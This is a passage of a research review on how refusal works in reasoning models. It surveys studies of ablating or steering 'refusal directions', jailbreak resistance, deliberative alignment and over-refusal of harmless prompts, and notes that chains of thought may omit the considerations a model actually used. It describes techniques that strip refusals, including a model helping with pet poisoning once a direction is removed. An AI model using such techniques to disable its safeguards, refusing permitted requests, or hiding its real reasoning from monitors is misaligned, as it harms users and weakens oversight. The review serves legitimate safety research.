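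Deciding whether to help someone through a locked door takes fewer steps than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that can solve such a problem without writing out its reasoning could consider the owner's consent, the likely motive and the emergency before its first word, and then write a chain of thought that mentions none of them. A brief or formulaic chain is therefore poor evidence that such a model used a cached verdict. This argument is weaker for the models in the refusal experiments, which are much smaller and older. They could probably weigh some considerations without writing them down, but nobody has measured how much.

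Models also seem to get better at reasoning without a written chain as they improve in general. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that this ability is stronger in models whose initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. If that continues, the point at which a model's text turns towards refusal will be increasingly weak evidence of when the model decided or what it took into account.

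## Does one direction still control refusal in reasoning models?

Removing one direction from the residual stream usually stops an ordinary chat model from refusing. A reasoning model's answer also depends on its chain of thought, so a refusal written there might still affect the answer after an experimenter removes the direction. If so, that direction can't be the whole mechanism behind refusal.

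Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on their four reasoning models, but found the direction differently. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Yamaguchi's team used only harmful and borderline requests, and compared those a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. This separates refusal from harm better, although the refused requests were probably still more harmful on average. They computed one direction from the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the whole chain of thought. The table shows how many of 487 new requests each model refused.

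| Model | Nothing removed | Prompt direction removed | Chain direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These drops are large, but a request seems to have counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full help. A model could therefore refuse a request half the time without it counting as refused. The team also tested 24 requests that all four models had always refused. Across the four models, the lowest average score after removal was 0.29, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B without the prompt direction, and the highest was 0.89, for the same model without the chain direction. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so refusal probably depends on more than one direction.

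Removing a direction also did more damage than it had in chat models. When the team removed the prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, 39.9% of its responses never finished. Removing the chain direction typically lowered scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5 to 30% of their original value. In the original experiment, chat models had lost very little on a knowledge exam. But the tests of the reasoning models require much longer reasoning, so small errors have more chances to build up, and some of the loss might occur whichever direction the team removed.

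Removing the direction could also change both the reasons a model wrote and its decision. In one example, a user asked how to poison neighbourhood pets. GPT-OSS-20B normally wrote that its policy disallowed this and refused. With the direction removed, it wrote that the user might want a piece of fiction, and helped.

### One direction or several?

Other experiments on the same models give conflicting results. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that cleanly disabled refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt overturned 4% of refusals, and removing one taken from the last token of the chain of thought overturned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent.

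In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3. He trained a classifier to separate harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, and took the directions along which its prediction changed fastest. He measured how often the model gave harmful help after he removed one, three or five of these directions or, for comparison, the difference-in-means direction.

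| Model | Nothing removed | Difference in means | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to disable most refusals in the smallest model, but the 8B model needed three. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, so general damage doesn't explain the result. However, only the first direction clearly made Qwen3-8B refuse harmless requests when Winninger added it. The second sometimes did, but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the rest did little or nothing. The extra directions may carry part of the refusal signal or something else that refusal needs.

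Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. The 14B model only weakly supports this, because even five directions barely affected its refusals. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, an earlier post on this work, reports that removing one direction can fail completely in Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, so the failure doesn't require a large model or a chain of thought.

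*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) contradicts the 14B result. In that paper, removing one direction from Qwen3-14B raised its harmful compliance from 11% to 91%. The experiments used different requests and different ways of finding the direction, and small differences in how researchers remove a direction can also change the result. When Reblitz-Richardson edited the refusal direction out of OLMo-3's weights, the model stopped refusing. Removing the same direction from the activations at one layer instead changed the model's decision on half of 100 harmful requests, and in two thirds of those cases the model switched from helping to refusing.

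Removing a single direction can still disable most refusals in some reasoning models, though the direction is harder to find and removing it may do more damage. A drop in refusals is evidence of this only if the model stays coherent. When a removal fails, a different direction or removal method might still work. These experiments don't show what the chain of thought contributes, because the models usually wrote a new one after the removal.

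### Separating the activations from the text

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, varied a model's activations and its chain of thought separately. They gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, and steered it by subtracting a refusal direction from its activations. They kept the model's original chain of thought in some conditions, and in others they deleted it or let the model write a new one.

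| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The chain's text is the same in the first two rows, so they isolate the effect of the activations. Steering overturned 39% of refusals with a direction taken from the end of the request, and 43% with one taken from the end of the chain. More than half of the refusals remained in both cases, whereas similar steering overturns most refusals in chat models.

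When Yang and colleagues deleted the original chain, compliance under steering rose from 39% to 70%. They conclude that the chain had been reinforcing refusal. However, they did not measure how often the model complies with no chain and no steering, and Ri and colleagues found that switching off thinking can by itself change a model's usual response. If, for example, this model would have answered 20 of the 100 requests with no chain and no steering, steering would have added only 50 points, not much more than the 39 it added with the chain in place.

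When the model wrote a new chain under steering, compliance rose to 94%. This is 24 points higher than with no chain, so the new text must have helped to produce compliance as well as removing an obstacle to it. The last row isolates the effect of the text. The model was given the chain it had written under steering, but answered without steering. It complied 48% of the time, and only the words of the chain differed from the first row. Compliance was 46 points higher when steering continued with the same chain, so the activations still mattered.

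The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from whichever layer worked best in each condition and the automatic classifier agreed with human labels on only 86% of a sample of 50 answers. One answer counted as compliance ended with advice to learn about defending computers instead. But misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 39% and 94%.

In one example, the prompt requested an article falsely accusing a president of heroin addiction. Without steering, the model's chain of thought opened with the observation that "the user is asking" for the article, then discussed the harm to the president's reputation. With steering, it opened with a statement that the model needed to write the article, followed by a plan for each paragraph. Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that the same difference in openings could determine whether this model refused,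 so steering may work partly by changing how the chain of thought begins.

### Could the chain just repeat a verdict?

These results are evidence against a single stored switch that is unaffected by what the model has written. They are still compatible with a cached verdict, because the model could write down its verdict and then be influenced by that text.

Suppose the sorting model stores a refusal score for each request and refuses if the total is above 0. It then writes "I shouldn't help with this", and reading that sentence adds 2 to the total. Steering subtracts 4, and a chain of thought written under steering subtracts 2 instead of adding 2. The table shows the results for three requests with stored scores of 1, 3 and 5.

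| Condition | Total for each request | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain, no steering | 3, 5, 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Original chain, steering | −1, 1, 3 | 1 of 3 |
| No chain, steering | −3, −1, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| New chain, steering | −5, −3, −1 | 3 of 3 |
| New chain, no steering | −1, 1, 3 | 1 of 3 |

The sorting model produces the same pattern as the measured rates of 0%, 39%, 70%, 94% and 48%, although it uses no reasons. Its activations and text both feed into one total, and the text only repeats the verdict. A model whose chain of thought contained real reasons for refusing could also produce these numbers.

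To tell these models apart, researchers could edit the original chain. For the request about the neighbour's door, one version would contain only the reasons, that the owner hasn't agreed and the user may want to steal. Another would contain only the verdict, "I shouldn't help with this". If the verdict alone protected refusal against steering as well as the full chain did, and the reasons alone gave no protection, the reasons would not be contributing to that protection. Yang and colleagues noticed that normal chains emphasised ethical reasons and steered ones left them out. But they did not check this across all the requests, or test whether removing the reasons would make the model comply.

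One of the original chains of thought in the paper looks more like a repeated verdict than careful weighing. Asked how to break into an official's email account, the model first said that this was illegal and unethical. It then went through possible methods out of what it called curiosity, repeated that it shouldn't consider them, and refused.

Reblitz-Richardson came closer to testing the effect of reasons by adding arguments to GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought. Arguments that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested. Arguments that a request was innocent made it answer six of ten requests it had always refused, and five of ten in a repeat. The model's refusals depend on what its chain of thought contains. But at least the strongest arguments for innocence combined a claim about the user with a conclusion about whether to help, so either part could have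 changed the outcome.

With these arguments, the activations shifted towards compliance along the refusal direction, but they shifted at least as far along about one in five random directions. The shift therefore does not show how the arguments worked, and the text may have changed the decision in some other way.

### Three signals in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a more elaborate mechanism for GPT-OSS-120B. It identifies three directions that can be separated in the residual stream, and describes what happened when the researchers steered along each:

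- A *harmful* direction captures how harmful the request seems before the model deliberates. Steering along it changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering made the model less capable.
- A *refusal* direction separated refusals from other responses better than the other two did. Yet steering along it didn't give reliable control, and sent the model into endless deliberation.
- A *mismatch* direction encodes whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together. Steering one way made the model comply almost immediately, and steering the other way made it doubt itself and reason in circles.

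The researchers interpret the harmful direction as an intuition and the mismatch direction as a control on whether the chain of thought can override it. On this account, refusal comes from the interaction of the intuition, the chain of thought and the control, rather than from any single direction. If that is right, the model can still revise an early harm signal, so the signal is not a cached verdict.

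The direction that best predicted refusal was poor at controlling it, so a probe may predict refusal accurately without identifying its cause.

The interpretation of the mismatch direction is less certain. If steering made the model rely more on its own reasoning, a model whose reasoning favoured refusal should have refused sooner, but it complied. The direction might instead be a general signal that something doesn't fit, which normally makes the model re-examine the request. Researchers could test this by giving the model a chain of thought with sound reasons to refuse, then steering in the direction that had produced quick compliance. Faster refusal would support the idea that steering increases reliance on reasoning, while compliance would mean the signal is probably closer to a general alarm. They could also test steering on mathematics problems, where there is no harm to detect but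 changing the model's reliance on its reasoning should have similar effects.

### Different models, different training

Yang and colleagues tested one model, and the three-signal account also comes from a single model, but the two models learned to reason in very different ways. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from about 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, and its developer documents no separate safety training. It may have copied the form of DeepSeek-R1's deliberation without learning to use the reasons. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train the GPT-OSS models on a written safety policy.

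Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both kinds of model, but the only one with policy training was also the largest, so we can't tell from their comparison whether that training makes refusal depend more on written reasons. A first step would be to repeat the five conditions from Yang and colleagues on GPT-OSS-20B, especially with chains that contain only the policy's reasons or only its verdict. A fairer comparison would use two copies of the same base model, one trained to imitate finished chains of thought and the other trained to reason from a policy.

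## What does training on a written safety policy teach a model?

Ordinary refusal training gives a model the right answers and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI teaches the model the rule as well. GPT-OSS-20B, which seems to deliberate rarely, but with some effect when it does, was trained to refuse with this method. Of the common training methods, this one should be the most likely to produce principled refusals, because the training text contains the reasons for each decision.

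OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, which began with o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier models failed partly because they had to answer immediately, and partly because they had to infer the safety standards from large sets of labelled examples. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also used written principles, with a model judging answers against them. But according to OpenAI, only those judgements go into training, so the trained model never learns the principles themselves.

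### From the policy to the weights

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Suppose it wants to teach this invented rule:

> Do not help anyone open a locked door unless they live there or someone inside is in immediate danger.

Software puts the rule in the system prompt and adds a user's request for help opening his neighbour's door without the key. The model writes a chain of thought that quotes the rule and notes that the user doesn't live there and hasn't mentioned any danger. Then it refuses. OpenAI matches the policy text to the category of request, so a question about break-ins comes with the rules on break-ins. A second model, the judge, also has the policy and scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

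OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains. If P(a | b) is the probability that the model writes a after reading b, the two steps are

sample (reasoning, answer) from P(reasoning, answer | policy, request)

train to raise P(reasoning, answer | request)

Researchers call this *context distillation*. The rule is no longer in the prompt, so to reproduce its earlier reasoning the model has to memorize the rule, or at least the parts that apply to requests like this one.

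In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates reasoning and answers for more requests, and a judge with access to the policy supplies the reward. If the model helps a user who is locked out of his own flat, the judge can confirm that the rule allows it, and training makes similar responses more likely. OpenAI calls this stage outcome-based, meaning the reward depends on the result and not on each step of the reasoning. No person writes any of the example answers or chains of thought.

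OpenAI published part of one of o1's chains of thought. A user had asked, in code, how to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace him. The model decoded the question and wrote that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggested something illegal. It also identified the encoding as an attempt to get round its policy, and it refused. A person applying a rule would also separate the site from the evasion. However, the model called the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed" before it wrote that it should check the policy, so checking may only have confirmed a decision it had already made.

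### What the early results support

In OpenAI's 2024 tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless XSTest prompts. But o1 could also think before answering, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who developed the method, also ran *ablations*, experiments that leave out part of a process to see what it contributes. In passages from their paper reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary, they report that fine-tuning on reasoning about the policy gave the models a strong starting tendency, which reinforcement learning then refined, and that the models generalised strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. They conclude that the method trains models to be "right for the right reasons".

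The ablations show only that both stages help, which could also be true of a model whose written reasons accompany its verdicts without producing them. The results on unfamiliar scenarios are better evidence of principled reasoning, but a verdict attached to a broad category of harm could also explain them, as with curriculum training.

A rule against helping burglars means the same in every language, so a model that has learned the rule should apply it in languages it didn't see in safety training. A small experiment, BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, found that this can fail. It extended about 1,000 policy-based training examples to several languages and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on them. Translating the chains of thought as well as the requests could determine whether the model was safe across languages or only in English. This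 suggests that the safe reasoning the model learned depended partly on particular words. A much larger model might connect the languages better.

### Recalling a rule and then using it

A model that has memorized the rule about doors still has to decide whether the user lives there and whether anyone is in danger, so storing the rule is different from storing a verdict. Applying the rule can also lead the model to conclude that it should help, which a model with only stored refusals would never do.

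If policy training teaches this procedure, it should help a model distinguish requests that it would otherwise lump together. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared it with simpler training in Llama-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model. They built 500 examples by OpenAI's recipe, using requests from 12 categories of harm. One version of each model learned to give a fixed refusal, another to reason from a long list of rules, and another to reason from a short policy with a few worked cases. The researchers then scored how much harmful help the models gave when they faced two kinds of jailbreak, with lower scores being safer:

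| Training | Llama, jailbreak A | Llama, jailbreak B | Deepthought, jailbreak A | Deepthought, jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.4 | 16.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| Fixed refusals | 32.0 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| Long policy | 33.9 | 13.6 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| Short policy with cases | 27.5 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) cites many studies in which plain refusal training generalised poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Yet here the models trained to give fixed refusals were safest in three of the four comparisons. They also refused harmless requests indiscriminately, while the models that reasoned kept more of their helpfulness.

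The models that reasoned may have examined each request more closely, or they may just have been less ready to refuse any request. A difference in readiness to refuse can't easily explain by itself Llama's result on jailbreak A, where the version trained on cases was both safer and more helpful with harmless requests than the version trained on fixed refusals. But the version trained on the long policy, which is closest to OpenAI's method, showed no such advantage.

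### Verdicts with citations

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI's training examples pair each category of request with its own part of the policy, so a model can learn to match "break-in" with the rule about doors, just as another model matches it with "refuse". If nearly all the break-in requests in training end in refusal, the model can also learn to refuse them and recite the rule without using it to decide.

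Fine-tuning does little to stop a model from reciting a safety policy without working out whether it applies. According to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), current methods weight the rules and the analysis that follows them equally. A model therefore gets as much credit for reproducing a line of policy as for working out whether that line applies. The line of policy is also easier to learn, because it recurs in many examples while the analysis changes with each request.

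The outcome-based reward can be too weak to correct a model that refuses without checking for exceptions. Suppose 95 of every 100 break-in requests in training deserve a refusal and the other five fall under an exception. A model that always refuses and cites the rule earns the reward 95 times, while one that checks for exceptions earns it 100 times, so training can teach a model how to apply the rule only through those five requests. A developer can strengthen the correction by including more exceptions, especially ones that look like ordinary break-ins.

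The policy a model learns is also fixed after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes safety prompts as "printed into the model weights". But OpenAI revises its rules, which it publishes in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of instruction require "refusal or extra caution". The October version replaced this with "refusal or safe completion", which allows a model to give whatever part of an answer is safe (OpenAI, 2025). A model that had learned only the April wording would keep using it until OpenAI retrained it or put the new wording in its prompt.

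Guan and colleagues expect safety policies to keep changing, and argue that training models to follow the current ones precisely builds the skill of aligning with any policy. Developers may gain most of that skill, as they learn how to retrain a model for each new policy. Some models do respond to a changed policy in their prompt, but following a policy given in the prompt is a different task from recalling one from training.

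In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues ask whether a model can keep the benefits of deliberative safety without writing out its reasoning. If it can, it may have learned a compiled principle, but its refusals of familiar requests wouldn't be enough to distinguish that from a cached verdict.

Jin and colleagues put the long policy in the prompts of three models that had not been trained on it, and all three became less helpful with harmless requests. They interpret the results as *rule-matching*. They suggest that a list of rules makes a model fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company, and miss harms that the list doesn't mention. With the long policy, Llama-3-8B's harmful score on jailbreak A rose from 38.4 to 63.8. But it also rose to 58.2 with the short policy and cases, so much of the rise may have come simply from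 asking this model to reason about safety.

### When a model copies another model's reasoning

Outside OpenAI, researchers often train a *student* model on reasoning written by a different model, the *teacher*. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six students (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the reasoning of seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion). Each teacher read the relevant policies and responded to a large set of labelled requests. A safety classifier filtered the responses, and the students learned from those that passed, without seeing the policies.

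Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students weren't reliably safer. If students learned their teachers' understanding of the policy, we would expect safer teachers to produce safer students. Students may instead learn whatever is easy for them to imitate. Small teachers also did more damage to their students' general ability. The largest student lost 48% to 57% of its performance after learning from the smallest teacher.

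Pathmanathan and Huang also had the students answer each harmful request eight times. In a significant share of the cases where a student had failed on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning. As in Yamaguchi and colleagues' reruns, a verdict settled before the chain of thought began can't explain this variation. A reliable procedure doesn't explain it either, because it would apply the same rule to the request on all eight tries.

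The unsafe answers stayed closer to what the student would have written before this training. Their average KL divergence from the original model was lower, and their activations at the last token were more similar to the original's. The researchers therefore chose, from the eight answers, the one whose activations at layer 12 least resembled the original model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three test sets, while picking at random made almost no difference. It also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a knowledge test. Successful attacks still fell by 22% to 48% when the students had also gone through reinforcement learning.

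Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour survives from the original model. Some of the similarity would arise anyway, because the training taught students to write policy-based refusals, and a response in that style will differ from the original model's whatever produces it. Their control partly answers this objection, since the same selection made almost no difference for ordinary chat models compared with their pre-trained versions. The students may therefore have two ways of responding, the old one and the policy-based one, and chance in sampling may help determine which they use.

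The training did make the tested student models harder to jailbreak. The success rate of repeated attacks that adapted to the model's answers fell from 68% to 18% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 88% to 68% for a Llama model with 1 billion. Qwen might not have improved this much by only copying the form of a policy argument, unless writing about harm makes a stored refusal easier to trigger.

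These students are weak evidence about OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI's model learns from its own reasoning. That reasoning contains steps the model could already carry out when shown the policy, whereas a student with 0.5 billion parameters may be copying steps it can't carry out itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also uses safety reasoning generated by the student itself, and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning ability in open models. By contrast, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and found that this compromised safety (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). Self-generated reasoning is probably easier for a model to use, but the model can still repeat it without reasoning from it.

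### Applying a rule without grasping its purpose

A model could apply its policy correctly every time and still not understand what the policy is for. The purpose of the rule about doors is to protect people and their homes from intruders. Imagine three models that have learned this rule. One cites it but decides by the type of request, one applies it as written, and one acts on its purpose. If they believe what the user tells them, they respond like this:

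| Request | Cites the rule | Applies the rule | Acts on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's door, no reason given | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| User's own door, key lost | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Neighbour's door, neighbour unconscious inside | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| User's own door, but a court has ordered him to stay away from his wife, who is inside | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
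| Neighbour's door, neighbour has asked him to turn off a burst pipe | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

The request about the unconscious neighbour tests whether a model applies the rule or only cites it. The court order and burst pipe requests test whether it understands the rule's purpose. Training could teach the wrong response to these two, because a grader that read the policy literally would mark a model down for refusing the husband in the court order case, whom the rule allows it to help, and for helping with the pipe, which the rule forbids.

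Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, similarly distinguishes knowing the rules from following them in the way we would want. He expects the method to teach the rules well, but fears that OpenAI is reducing alignment to not technically breaking written rules. A reader's comment under his post gives an industrial example. A manual sets a maximum pressure for a tank, but experienced operators know that the engineers left a margin and that they may have to exceed the limit in a dire emergency. The manual doesn't mention this, so a model that had learned only the manual would keep to the limit whatever the consequences.

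Jin and colleagues give an example closer to refusal, in which a university instructor wants sample code for attacking a teaching website that he hosts himself in a controlled lab. A rule against all cyberattack code forbids this, even though he would be attacking only his own site. After the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning about cases, it cited the controlled setting and offered to explain how common web attacks work. That response fits the rule's purpose better than a refusal does, but this is only one example, and the model may have learned from similar cases that classrooms are an exception.

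A model that acts on a rule's purpose also gives more weight to claims that a user may have made up, or that the model may have invented itself, as in the excuses that Yong and Bach found. A developer may therefore prefer a literal rule with few exceptions. OpenAI includes broad goals alongside the rules in its Model Spec, but considers the goals "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict.

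OpenAI has since changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that ChatGPT's models had learned to either comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent, which made them brittle when the intent was unclear. The newer training focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. This is closer to the purpose of a safety rule, because the answer is what could help someone do harm. It also makes a stored verdict of "refuse" less useful, since the best response to a biology question may be a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details.

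Knowing a rule's purpose matters most in situations its writers didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures, just as people usually expand a written policy after finding cases it missed.

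*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model in beneficial traits by rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios. The traits included truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside its training. Concern for human well-being is closer to the purpose of a safety rule than the rule's wording is, but a model can have a general tendency to behave well without knowing why a particular rule exists. The result also weakens an argument for deliberative alignment. If rewarding good conduct in some settings improves it in others, o1's success in unfamiliar scenarios may have come partly from a similar broad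 change in behaviour, and not only from applying the rules it had learned.

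## Does giving reasons in training change how refusal works?

Researchers could test what written reasons contribute by training copies of one base model on the same requests and varying only whether the answers include reasons. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) came close to this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

They trained each model in three ways. For plain imitation, they used ready-made answers to 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones. For imitation with reasoning, they added chains of thought, written by GPT-4o, that explain why a request is safe or harmful. The third method, ORPO, is preference training without reasoning. It trains the model on a better and a worse answer to each prompt, making the better one relatively more likely. ORPO needs such pairs, so they had to use a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Comparing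 the two imitation versions with each other is therefore fairer than comparing either with ORPO.

### A different refusal direction

The team computed a difference-in-means refusal direction at each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from imitation with reasoning.

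They also measured the size of the difference at each layer, relative to the typical size of the activations there. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked between layers 22 and 30 under plain imitation and ORPO, then declined. When training included reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Gemma didn't fit this pattern. Its reasoning-trained version had high values around layers 24 to 26 and again at layers 36 and 37.

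Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning creates a distinct pathway to refusal. But the difference in the refusal direction might only reflect what the model is about to write. The reasoning-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen start with a chain of thought whether or not a request is harmful. If the team measured the direction at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, these models were about to write a chain of thought, while the others were about to refuse. The direction could then differ even if a cached verdict decided whether the model refused a few sentences later.

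The Llama results are some evidence against this explanation. In the published examples, the reasoning-trained version of Llama refuses plainly harmful requests without a chain of thought, yet its direction was still distinct.

Training also changed which components most influenced refusal, though not consistently. In Llama, the strongest influence moved from an attention head in layer 30 to layer 31's *MLP* (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. This influence could move between components without making refusal more dependent on reasons, so the models' behavior is more informative.

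### Fewer needless refusals

The team tested the models on two sets of harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
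| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in every model compared with plain imitation. In Gemma, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 90 to 2. Llama and Gemma also gave fewer harmful answers, so these two models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more reluctant to refuse.

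Yet ORPO, which trains without reasons, resisted attacks best in all three models, and it also over-refused less than plain imitation. In Llama, it beat training with reasoning on all three measures. Training on comparisons between answers can therefore help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even without reasons, although some of ORPO's advantage may come from its different prompts.

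The over-refusal figures depend on a list of stock refusal phrases, so a refusal in unusual words would be counted as a helpful answer. The team also tried a safety classifier, which found almost no over-refusal in any trained version of Gemma. This doesn't contradict the original figures, because the classifier checks for harmful content and a needless refusal contains none.

One of Llama's chains of thought shows how a model can give reasons and still sort requests by type. A user asked for social media posts hinting that a public figure had secretly joined the crowd on January 6. Llama described this as "creative and persuasive content", classed it as safe and wrote the posts. Its reasoning did not address how a false rumour might harm the person.

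### What each method costs

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off among three goals: spreading refusal over many components so that disabling a few doesn't remove it, strengthening safety without making the model less capable, and correcting mistakes with small edits inside the network. None of their methods achieved all three. Models trained with ORPO refused too many harmless requests, while training on reasoning often made answers longer, which takes more computation.

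Steering towards refusal worked best on the reasoning-trained Gemma. Applied at the layers where the model's refusal signal was strong, it cut harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2% and hardly changed the model's score on a knowledge test. The same method barely affected the reasoning-trained Qwen, where harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 30.8%. In the plain-imitation Qwen, they fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but the knowledge score halved. Steering severely lowered Llama's knowledge score under every training method.

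The evidence for this trade-off comes from three fairly small models and a few methods, so it may not hold generally. Each steering result also comes from a single run. When the team ran one version of Gemma twice under matched conditions, 7% of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

### Where the reason comes in the answer

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the refusals more precisely. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same but changing the wording of the answers. Some answers contained only a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some contained only an explanation of what was wrong, and some contained both. The table shows how many harmless XSTest questions the models then answered.

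| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 83% |

All these versions answered at most 8% of plainly harmful requests, so training on reasons had not stopped the models from refusing. One Llama model, trained on stock refusals followed by reasons, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained only on reasons explained how, but still warned a user against blowing up a house.

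Adding reasons after a stock refusal made over-refusal slightly worse. The model writes "I'm sorry" before it gives the reason, so training can link the apology to alarming words without the reason affecting whether the model refuses. If the answer instead begins with what is wrong with counterfeiting money, the model has to identify something about the request before it can write the first sentence.

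Even a neutral opening caused much of the drop in answers to harmless questions. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of these questions instead of 71%. A fixed phrase, whatever it means, seems to make it easy for the model to treat everything that looks harmful alike.

In another experiment, the researchers added the stock refusal only to training answers for harmful requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on reasons only. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. For "kill", the effect was small (76% compared with 82%, or three questions out of 50). Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence of verdict-level learning, because the researchers could attach extra refusals to a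 word by changing about 51 training answers.

Training on reasons that name the requested act may teach a model which feature of a request matters, and so give it a more accurate category of harm. The model could still apply a cached verdict to that category. Kim and Kim didn't test whether a refusal changes when new facts remove the reason for it.

### Safety training that mostly shifts the balance

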